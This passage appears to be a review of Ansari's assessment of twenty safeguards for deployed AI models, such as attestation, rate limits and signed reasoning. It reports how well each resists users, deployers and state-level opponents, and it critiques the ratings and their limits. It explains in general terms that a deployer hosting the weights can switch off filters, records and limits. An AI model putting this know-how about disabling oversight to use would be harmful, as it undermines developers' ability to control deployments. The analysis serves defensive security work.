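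Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism could stop four kinds of opponent: the developer, the deployer (the company that runs the model or builds a service on it), the user, and someone who retrains the model. Each opponent could have low, medium or high capability, with governments at the top. For every combination, Ansari rated the mechanism adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

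| Opponent's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, but three were partly effective: attestation, rate limits, and the digital signatures that some companies attach to a model's reasoning and its requests to use other software. The other seventeen were inadequate, mostly because such a deployer can run the model on its own servers and switch off the filters, records and limits.

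The result for deployers matters most to a developer that supplies weights to other companies. Many safeguards that work well against users depend on the host's cooperation, so they become much weaker when the host is the threat. Amazon and Google have enormous technical resources, but they also have contracts, reputations and large businesses to protect, so a hostile government that had obtained the weights would fit Ansari's worst case better.

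The ratings for attestation itself are less convincing. Ansari considered it adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability, although the weaker opponent should be easier to stop. The ratings for people who retrain a model have the same pattern. Ansari also treated compromise of the attestation system mainly as a risk from state-level opponents, but TEE.fail cost under $1,000, so a medium-sized company that owned its servers could probably carry out that attack too.

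Ansari also argued that the AI industry could not run a credible attestation system by itself because it would need an independent authority to check the evidence. That makes sense if the public has to rely on the result. Anthropic and a host have less need of such an authority, because the chip maker could sign the reports and Anthropic could check them itself. They would need an outsider only if they disagreed about what a report meant or if the host had made the chip.

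The review has several limits, most of which Ansari acknowledges. One person assigned nearly all the ratings. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two. Agreement was 0.74 on a standard measure, which researchers usually call substantial, but 0.53 on a stricter version. Nobody else checked the ratings of how the mechanisms perform against different opponents, including the finding about state-level deployers.

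Ansari also searched the companies' documentation by keyword instead of reading all of it. The evidence for Amazon came from a single guide of about 4,800 pages. Ansari left out Microsoft because its service overlapped with OpenAI's, although Microsoft's version of Claude divides responsibility differently. The May documents predate OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Amazon's decision to review Fable traffic itself, so the readiness ratings may already understate what companies can do. The zero for state-level deployers is less likely to have changed, because both systems still need a deployer willing to run them.
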